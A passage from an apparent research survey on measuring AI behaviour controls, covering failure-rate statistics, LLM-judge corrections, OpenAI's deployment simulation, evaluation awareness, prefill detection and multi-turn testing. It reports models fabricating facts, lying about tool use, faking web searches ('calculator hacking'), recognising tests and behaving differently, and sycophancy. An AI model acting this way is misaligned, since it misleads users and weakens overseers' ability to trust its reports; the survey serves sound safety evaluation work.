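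The method treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would miss any mistake that Claude and the classifiers share. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat, so outside researchers could use a similar method to look for a filter's false alarms there. They might find harmless requests, such as one about a paladin's sword, that a hand-written list would probably leave out.

### When no failure appears

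A sample with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a well-known discussion of this point to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, writing in 1983. If the true rate is r, the probability that n independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

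(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. *SignalCount* (2026) uses a 10% probability instead, which lowers the bound to 2.3/n. It also shows how quickly high rates become implausible. If 1% of records matched a search, only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 records would contain no matches.

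The rule applies to every rate in a filter test. A filter that blocks none of 5,000 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.06%, which is higher than that of Anthropic's 2026 system in production. A filter that catches all of 50 attacks could still miss 6% of similar ones. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

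### Two controls on the same prompts

When testers run two controls on the same prompts, the evidence about which is better comes from the prompts where only one of them fails. Suppose control A fails on 60 of 10,000 prompts, control B fails on 40, and both fail on 30 of the same prompts. A alone fails on 30 prompts and B alone on 10. If the controls were equally good, each of these 40 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

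z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2.

A tester who treated the same results as separate samples would compare failure rates of 0.6% and 0.4%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.1 points, so z is about 2.0, barely above the usual cutoff of 1.96. This unpaired calculation ignores the 30 shared failures.

Pairing helps less when the controls fail on different prompts. If A and B shared only 5 failures, the counts would be 55 and 35, and z would be 2.1. A handful of disagreements is weak evidence, even if they all favour the same control. If two equally good controls disagreed on just three prompts, one of them would do better on all three a quarter of the time.

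Two controls that generate new replies will sometimes disagree by chance. These disagreements don't favour either control, so the test is still valid, but they make a real difference harder to detect.

Testing both filters on the same messages also saves labelling. When two filters make the same decision, they are either both right or both wrong, so a tester needs to label only their disagreements to find out which makes more errors. The two toxicity classifiers that Zhao and colleagues ran on WildChat disagreed on 6.7% of user messages. A tester could compare them by labelling a sample of those messages, then counting errors on harmful and harmless ones separately to see whether the better filter catches more harm or raises fewer false alarms.

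### Repeated users and copied prompts

These formulas assume that conversations are independent. One person who pastes game statistics into a chatbot every evening could produce dozens of false alarms, all for the same reason. If each user contributes m conversations and the results for any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five conversations from each of 2,000 users and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 10,000 conversations are worth about 5,600 independent ones. A filter always makes the same decision on exact copies of a prompt, so ρ is 1 and a thousand copies count as one.

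Testers can avoid this problem by taking one conversation per user. Or they can keep all the conversations and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole users, with all their conversations, and keep both controls' results for each conversation paired. Testers can roughly group conversations by user with WildChat's scrambled IP addresses, but not with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no user identifiers.

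Published results don't always correct for dependence between examples. The confidence intervals in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* come from paired resamples but don't account for any dependence between SWE-chat sessions from the same repository. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* is stricter. It treats one dataset as too small to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, because that requires 29 independent cases and the dataset had only 23 different templates for harmless requests.

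### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

When an LLM judge counts failures, its errors change the measured rate. Let θ be the true failure rate and p the rate the judge reports. The judge correctly marks a share q₁ of the failures and a share q₀ of the acceptable replies. Then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term counts the failures the judge catches, and the second counts the acceptable replies it marks as failures. Solving for θ gives the correction:

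θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating q₀ and q₁ from replies that people have also labelled, then applying this formula. They show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. A judge with the same q₁ (0.9) and q₀ (0.995) as the filter in the first example would report a failure rate of 0.59% when the true rate is 0.1%, and would overstate any rate below about 5%.

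The correction is fragile for rare failures. With q₀ = 0.995, the formula turns 0.59% back into 0.1%, but if the tester had estimated q₀ as 0.994, the result would be slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of replies in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failed replies that people labelled. With 100,000 test replies and 1,000 acceptable replies labelled by people, the standard error is about 0.25 points, two and a half times the rate the tester wants to measure. Nearly all of this error comes from the m₀ term, so testing more replies would hardly reduce it.

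For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read everything the judge flags. In this example, they would read about 590 replies and find 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by q₁ gives an estimate of 100 failures, or 0.1%. This doesn't require knowing q₀, but the tester still has to estimate q₁ from known failures.

If the judge is equally accurate for two controls, its errors shrink the measured difference between the controls but don't reverse it. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. With J = 0.6, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.

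But a control can change how replies look, which can change the judge's accuracy. Suppose control A fails 10% of the time and control B 8%, and the judge catches 90% of the failures of both. If the judge also wrongly marks 5% of A's acceptable replies and 9% of B's as failures, perhaps because B's are terser, then B will appear worse than A, with a measured failure rate of 15.5% against 13.5%.

Applying one correction to both controls won't fix this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where the judges' J differed by about 0.3 between the models. With a shared correction, the estimated difference between the models was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. In simulations with a mismatch this large, the shared correction was less accurate than no correction. Fiedler recommends checking J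 for each model separately, which for runtime controls means having people label some replies produced under each control.

### Oversampling likely failures

Testers can find more failures by sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely. They can then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain 120 failures, and a classifier marks 1,000 conversations as suspicious, including 100 of the failures. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about one failure. A sample of 500 suspicious conversations and 500 others would contain about 50.

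Each sampled suspicious conversation then represents 2 in the full set, and each of the others represents 198. If the tester finds 50 failures among the suspicious conversations and none among the others, the estimate is 50 × 2 = 100. The method is correct on average, but about one time in ten the sample will include a failure the classifier overlooked, and that one conversation will raise the estimate to 298.

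In this example, oversampling cuts the standard error from about 109 failures to about 63. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 20 failures outside the suspicious group. If the classifier had missed only 2, the standard error would be about 22. Finding no failures among the 500 conversations sampled from outside the group would also be weak reassurance, because the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6%, or almost 600 failures in the 99,000 conversations they represent.

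Weighting also makes other measurements less precise. For a quantity unrelated to the classifier's choice, such as average reply length, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is about 510, so the 1,000 weighted conversations give an estimate about as precise as 510 unweighted ones would.

Testers need the weights to predict failure rates in ordinary use, but not to find out which of two controls fails less often on difficult conversations. The filter being tested is a poor choice of classifier for finding suspicious conversations, because the harmful material it misses would all be in the thinly sampled group.

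A model may give a harmful reply to a prompt only once in many thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate this risk, drawing replies from a second model that fails more often. Each reply is weighted by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the second model. A reply with probability 0.001 under the tested model and 0.1 under the second therefore counts as 0.01 of a reply. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that uses activation steering to create the unsafe second model.

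Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the second model fails in different ways from the tested one. A harmful reply that the second model rarely writes may never appear in the sample, or may get such a large weight that it dominates the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* instead samples from the tested model itself and shifts computation during generation towards the more informative partial replies.

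## Regenerating the next reply in a recorded conversation

Failure rates measured on recorded conversations are useful predictions only if they are close to the rates in real use. Williams and colleagues tested this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models by comparing forecasts from regenerated replies with the models' behaviour after release. They call the method deployment simulation.

### From a sampled message to a checked forecast

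The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model writes one reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live product's. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any it finds to a list of tracked failures. Each failure has a fixed grading prompt, and the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast of that failure's rate after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on its real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

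The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes enterprise accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded each final reply for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background.

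The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the team registered them publicly before looking at the outcomes. It filed a first set in March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set in April, after improving the simulation. The revised forecasts were still blind, but the team did not make them entirely in advance. It made the forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

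### What the forecasts got right

Across 60 combinations of failure and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The correlation is high partly because the rates vary widely. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true almost 150 times as often as it mentioned being in an evaluation, and any forecast that got such differences roughly right would correlate well with the real rates.

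Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI's usual test for this uses difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, and it covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than guessing. Some of those small changes may be noise.

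In simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, the audit also found the one new form of misbehaviour that the team knew of in this period. GPT-5.1 had started to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, which the team calls calculator hacking. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common.

### No better overall than last time's rates

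Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would also beat the simplest forecast, that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support this prediction (p = 0.66).

The test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, then

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

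A lower loss is better. It gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two adds about 100 times as much to the loss when the failure occurs in 300 of 100,000 replies as when it occurs in 3.

The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 failures, but a slightly higher average loss. Three of them had the largest effect on the average:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real rate |
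|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Leaving out fabricated facts would have made the average favour the simulation, while leaving out lying about tools would have made the simulation's result much worse. Correcting an error in the registered data also changed which method the average favoured. The data gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and with that figure the average favoured the simulation, though not significantly (p = 0.20).

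The simulation had a smaller error than the simple forecast for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will be stable, so a developer can't choose the better forecast for each failure.

The simulation had a lower average loss than forecasts based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), and it was closer for six of the nine failures those forecasts cover. The team doesn't treat this result as confirmed, because it corrected an error in the forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

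### Prefix shift and the sampling environment

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the prefixes were recorded, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. Let F be the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's prefixes, M the rate with GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and R the real rate. Then

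F / R = (F / M) × (M / R).

The first factor is the error from the shift in prefixes, since both runs use the same model and simulation software. The second is the error from the environment, since the prefixes come from the right period and only the conditions differ. The two errors can partly cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the rate and the environment cut it to a quarter, the forecast would be half the real rate, making the simulation look more accurate than it is.

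The environment caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment, no failure's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this difference.

Prefix shift was smaller but will be harder to remove. For the typical failure, rates varied more during a single model's release than between successive models. The team drew prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better.

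OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller environment errors in a later version of the simulation, with a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer can check its forecasts only if it keeps the same measurement procedure until the results are in.

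Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the response to each command. They tested the method on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown the real and simulated endings of a session mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past command results and read-only network services.

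### WildChat in place of private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the experiment with public data. It had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the final reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

The gap in average error mentioned earlier, a factor of 2.44 against 1.75 for recent private conversations, is statistically significant (p = 0.00014). Most failures had average errors below a factor of three. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing but still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

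The graders in these tests could read the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Some failures do depend on what the model knew, though, and a grader who sees only a false statement can't easily tell a lie from a mistake.

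### A separate analysis with five models

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider WildChat analysis that added OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5 and tracked 19 kinds of failure. Its figures differ from those above because it covers more models. The WildChat forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. They also tended to rank the five models correctly on a given failure, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. The WildChat test reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to the real one, even though people wrote those conversations before the behaviour existed.

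WildChat was much worse at predicting failures in agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such failures were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The size of that gap is doubtful because, in the same analysis, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 without access to the model's reasoning, and six of the eight failures in that average are the agentic ones. A few extreme cases may have produced the figure of 37. But a measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly larger errors for these failures, and WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work.

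### Ranking models from four companies

A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from companies that can't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, rather than check for the failures on OpenAI's list, because companies have different rules about permitted content.

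The resulting ranking largely agreed with published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the tools, and tries to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight, from the model being tested. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

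The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. About 3% of the prompts were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. Behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a general tendency that also governs how a model acts when more is at stake. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

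Release dates could also contribute to similar rankings. Scores on both tests followed a similar trend over time, so the tests might rank models similarly even if they measure quite different faults. Comparing models released within a few weeks of each other would help rule this out.

Replacing the judge with o3 changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges may favour OpenAI's models. A judge from another company would be a better check for this bias.

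### Whether models take regenerated chats for tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or an evaluation. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

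| | Real conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. Most of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one person replied that tool errors and other surprises can also lead a model to flag a conversation as a possible test.

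Some of the traditional evaluations were easy to recognise because they included competition mathematics and coding tasks with a fixed answer file. Petri's invented scenarios are a harder comparison. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a Petri transcript next to one of 20 WildChat conversations and asked which was more realistic. The models picked the Petri transcript 1% to 14% of the time, depending on the model. After the team used feedback from the tested model to revise each step of the scenario, the range rose to 6% to 26%.

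The more realistic scenarios also produced different failures. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused the blunt requests in the original scenarios. A control tuned on unrealistic tests could therefore target the wrong failures.

A model may suspect that it is being evaluated even when the prefix is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect the models rather than the simulation. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally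 common in real and simulated sessions. Testers should measure awareness again for each new model, especially if tools are involved.

### Whether models notice replies that are not their own

A recorded prefix usually contains replies that the tested model didn't write, which researchers call an off-policy history. For example, a current model that continues a WildChat conversation has to follow replies by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The awareness figures for GPT-5.2 don't cover this problem, because the simulated conversations continued GPT-5.2's own chats.

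Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect such replies. They began with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the assistant's turn. They counted it as detection if the model, when asked afterwards, said the text was not its own, and as resistance if it returned to its usual answer.

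Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. Detection often did not coincide with resistance, meaning a return to the model's usual answer. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, the case closest to a recorded prefix, Opus 4.5 resisted the insertion without detecting it in 28% of cases. It detected the insertion but kept the inserted answer in only 4%. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's own preference mainly affected resistance.

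Resistance to the recorded replies is the larger concern for tests of control. Suppose the recorded assistant has already agreed that the woman's brother doesn't care about her, and the tester wants to know whether a control stops the model from agreeing again. If the tested model would never have taken that position, it may abandon it without any control. The uncontrolled failure rate would then be low, so the control would seem to have little effect.

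Wang and colleagues also took conversations from HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant and replaced some assistant turns with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced turns from original ones. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced turn as more likely to be inserted about 80% of the time. Every model saw the same conversations, so none had written the original turns either, and the test measures how well a model spots a substitution. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn.

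Suspicion was more common when the history contained serious misconduct. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of such histories when asked. The test included no comparable histories that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so some of these denials may be a reaction to the content. In another experiment, the testing software left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results considerably.

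A tester can check the exact text the model receives for such traces. Testers can also report results for opening messages separately, since these have no earlier replies for the model to notice. If a control works on opening messages but not on later ones, the off-policy history is one possible reason, though later messages may also be harder.

### From comparing models to comparing controls

In its later reports, OpenAI supplements forecasts of absolute rates with a comparison of the old and new models, which answer the same prefixes in the same simulation. If the simulation halves every failure rate, real rates of 40 and 20 in 100,000 will appear as 20 and 10, but their ratio will still be correct. A tester could use the same method to compare one model with and without a new system prompt, steering or a filter.

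The Astra simulation shows how precise such a comparison can be. The monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of the 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if no task was flagged for both models, McNemar's test gives

z = (73 − 34) / √(73 + 34) ≈ 3.8,

and any overlap would make the result stronger. Awareness of the test doesn't seem to explain it. Among tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer such flags.

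A precise result can still be a poor forecast. The published checks of these forecasts are for new models. In one, monitoring of OpenAI's internal traffic showed that serious misbehaviour rose with GPT-5.6 Sol by about as much as in the simulation. The closest evidence for controls is Anthropic's comparison of its filters on WildChat and live traffic, which measured only how often the filters refused requests.

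The effects of controls may be harder to forecast than those of new models. Many are modest, and the simulation was right about only 8 of the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content. That record may understate how accurate a paired comparison would be, because the forecasts had to predict changes between periods with different users and conversations. But the simulation's errors may not cancel out in a paired comparison. The simulation produced far too little calculator hacking, for example, so it would be a poor test of an instruction meant to prevent that behaviour. Steering could also change the model's reasoning as well as its reply, which might make the graders more or less accurate.

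Another problem is that the earlier replies in a recorded conversation were written without the control, whereas a control in use would shape those replies too. If the control prevents the assistant from giving way in its first reply, the user may never send the difficult second message.

A proper validation would need a live service that switches the control on for a random half of its users. Before the experiment, the developer would simulate both conditions on earlier conversations, register the predicted difference, and fix the graders and the control's settings. Afterwards, the graders would score real conversations from both groups, and people would check a sample from each to see whether the graders were less accurate for one group. Regenerating replies in each group's conversations, with the control on or off as it was originally, would show whether prediction errors came from the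 prefixes or the environment, as it did for GPT-5.4.

The experiment should test several behaviour controls with effects of different sizes, plus one that should have no effect, and count false refusals as well as the target failure. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 35 failures per 100,000 conversations would require roughly 300,000 independent conversations per group. For a common failure that falls from 5% to 3.5%, about 2,800 per group would be enough. An academic team could run the smaller experiment by offering a free chatbot to users who consent to publication of their conversations, as WildChat did.

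OpenAI may already have some of the data needed to test this method on runtime controls. Williams and colleagues mention that updates to ChatGPT's system prompt complicated their comparison of failure rates over time. Each update changed the prompt but not the model. If OpenAI kept the old and new prompts, it could regenerate replies under both and check whether the simulated difference matches the change in real conversations. Other events in the same week could affect the result because the updates weren't randomly assigned, but many updates together would give a first estimate of how well the method works.

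## Testing control over many turns, when the user's next message can change

A user's message responds to the assistant's previous reply, so once a control changes that reply, the rest of a recorded conversation may no longer fit. Tests that regenerate a single reply avoid this problem by stopping before the user responds, but they can't show whether a control still works after ten turns or how it changes the course of a conversation.

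### Why the record stops fitting

Suppose the invented conversation about the brother who cancels dinner has a third turn. In the second turn, the assistant agreed that he clearly doesn't value his sister. She now writes that, since they both see it, she wants help telling him not to come at Christmas. A control against sycophancy would change the assistant's reply so that it declines to judge her brother from two cancelled dinners. Her recorded message would then make no sense, because it assumes the assistant agreed with her. She might have argued, phoned her brother or closed the chat instead, and we can't tell which from the record.

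The control affects the third reply in two ways. It changes how the model answers a given message, and by changing the second reply it also changes which message the model has to answer. Suppose 80% of users press for a harsher step after the assistant agrees with them, but only 30% do after it declines to take sides. When users press, the model gives way 50% of the time without the control and 20% with it. When they don't, the figures are 10% and 5%. The rate of giving way in the third reply is then

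without the control: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

with the control and the recorded messages: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 17%

with the control and the users' new messages: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

In this case the recorded messages make the control look less effective than it is. If the assistant's refusal to take sides led every user to press it, the true rate would be 20%, and the recorded messages would make the control look more effective than it is. Researchers have tried four ways to deal with this problem: resending the recorded messages anyway, writing follow-ups that fit almost any reply, having a language model play the user, and recruiting people.

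### Resending the same messages

Lu and colleagues took several conversations in which Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B had behaved badly towards a user played by a person or another model. They sent the same user messages again, this time using activation capping to keep the model close to its normal manner. In one conversation, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

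These replays show that capping can improve replies under sustained pressure. The user in the first conversation keeps escalating as if the model had encouraged them, so the capped model may face a more stubborn person than it would in real use. But a developer would most want to know whether a real user would have calmed down, and a replay can't show that.

The replays also can't measure how often capping helps, because the researchers picked a few conversations that went wrong and used them to validate their capping settings. A conversation chosen for its bad ending may go better on a second attempt even without capping, so a fair comparison needs fresh uncapped runs.

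In the same study, Lu and colleagues analysed about 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations and found that the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the model's normal persona. Replaying fixed user messages therefore removes a large source of noise and isolates the control's direct effect. It also removes the main way a better early reply could improve later ones, which is by changing what the user says next.

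Lu and colleagues found that resending the exact user messages did not dramatically disrupt the conversations. Other testers could check this by having a judge mark the first user message that no longer fits the preceding reply, then reporting results up to that point separately.

### Follow-ups that fit almost any reply

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used test conversations of 20 turns. Each began with an ordinary request and continued with the same 19 follow-ups, which referred back to the conversation without naming a subject. A follow-up of this kind, such as a request for more detail on the last point, makes sense after nearly any answer.

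Each method had to make Qwen3-8B keep bringing up one of five concepts from AxBench, such as islands or textures. Each was tested in 30 conversations, six per concept. A reply succeeded if an LLM judge found the concept at least somewhat present and the writing at least somewhat fluent. The team's method, CCS, removes from a steering vector the directions that examples of other concepts share. Linear-AcT transforms activations at several layers. The start and end figures are averages over the first three and last three turns.

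| Method | Success at start | Success at end | Concept present at end | Fluent at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Mean-difference steering | 36% | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% | 59% | 76% |
| CCS | 93% | 80% | 98% | 83% |

Under the system prompt, the model still writes fluently but mentions the concept less and less. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this kind of fading to models paying less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. Steering doesn't fade in the same way because it acts on every new token. But each damaged reply becomes part of the history for the next, and mean-difference steering ended up producing loops of repeated text.

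CCS's 9-point lead over prompting in the last three turns could easily be due to chance. Those turns give 90 replies per method. Even if all the replies were independent, the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of that size would be about 6 points. Replies within a conversation are probably not independent, which adds to the uncertainty.

The test also favours steering in some respects. After the first turn, the judge no longer checked whether a reply addressed the user's request, so a model could still succeed by talking about islands whatever the user asked. The system prompt was a single sentence, and repeating it later might have prevented some of the decline. Xenos and colleagues designed CCS themselves and tested only one model over many turns. The result is still a reason to test beyond the first reply, because prompting beat CCS on all three models in their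 single-reply AxBench tests.

Fixed follow-ups take few resources to run and give every method the same user messages, but the messages don't change in response to the model's replies. A real user who received the same sentence five times would complain rather than ask for more detail. Neutral questions also put no pressure on the model, so a test for sycophancy would need fixed messages that push back, for example by disagreeing and asking the assistant to reconsider.

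A fixed second message works best when it has nothing to do with the first reply. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer a harmless question in character as one of their 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question on another subject. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the model's normal persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The harmful question would be just as natural after a first reply written under a control method, so a tester could use this design to check whether the method's effect lasts into the next turn.

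### Training a model to write the user's side

A simulated user can react to whatever the assistant writes. The usual method is to instruct a chat model to play a user, but developers have trained these models to be cooperative, articulate and thorough, which many users are not. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model, UserLM, to predict users' messages.

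UserLM's training and test data come from the 384,336 English conversations left in WildChat after near-duplicates were removed. All of a user's conversations are on the same side of the split. GPT-4o summarised the user's general aim in each conversation, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. A conversation with three turns gives four training examples, and in the last, the correct output is a special token that ends the conversation.

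The best version of UserLM has 8 billion parameters and started from a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant. Versions that started from a chat model were worse at predicting what users write.

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM with prompted chat models in several tests. A detector of AI-written text put the average likelihood that a human wrote the opening messages at 80% for UserLM, 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked the user for the answer. UserLM avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. UserLM was also much better at predicting when real users had ended their conversations.

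The choice of simulator made a large difference to the assistant's results. On 65 coding and mathematics tasks, the GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but no real users attempted these tasks. UserLM passed on about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and more often added requirements of its own. Real users also leave out information and add requirements, but if UserLM does so more often than they do, the assistant's score with UserLM will be too low.

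### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated users would rank assistants as people do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid crowdworkers worked on mathematics problems or documents with one of nine models. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks with the same models, and an LLM judge rated the assistants. The researchers compared the judge's ratings with the workers' across 27 groups, each combining a model with a difficulty level or document type.

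A basic simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the workers' ratings for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each real user, including how briefly they wrote and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. In the mathematics task, the profile also cut the average simulated message from about 90 words to 24, closer to the workers' average of 16.

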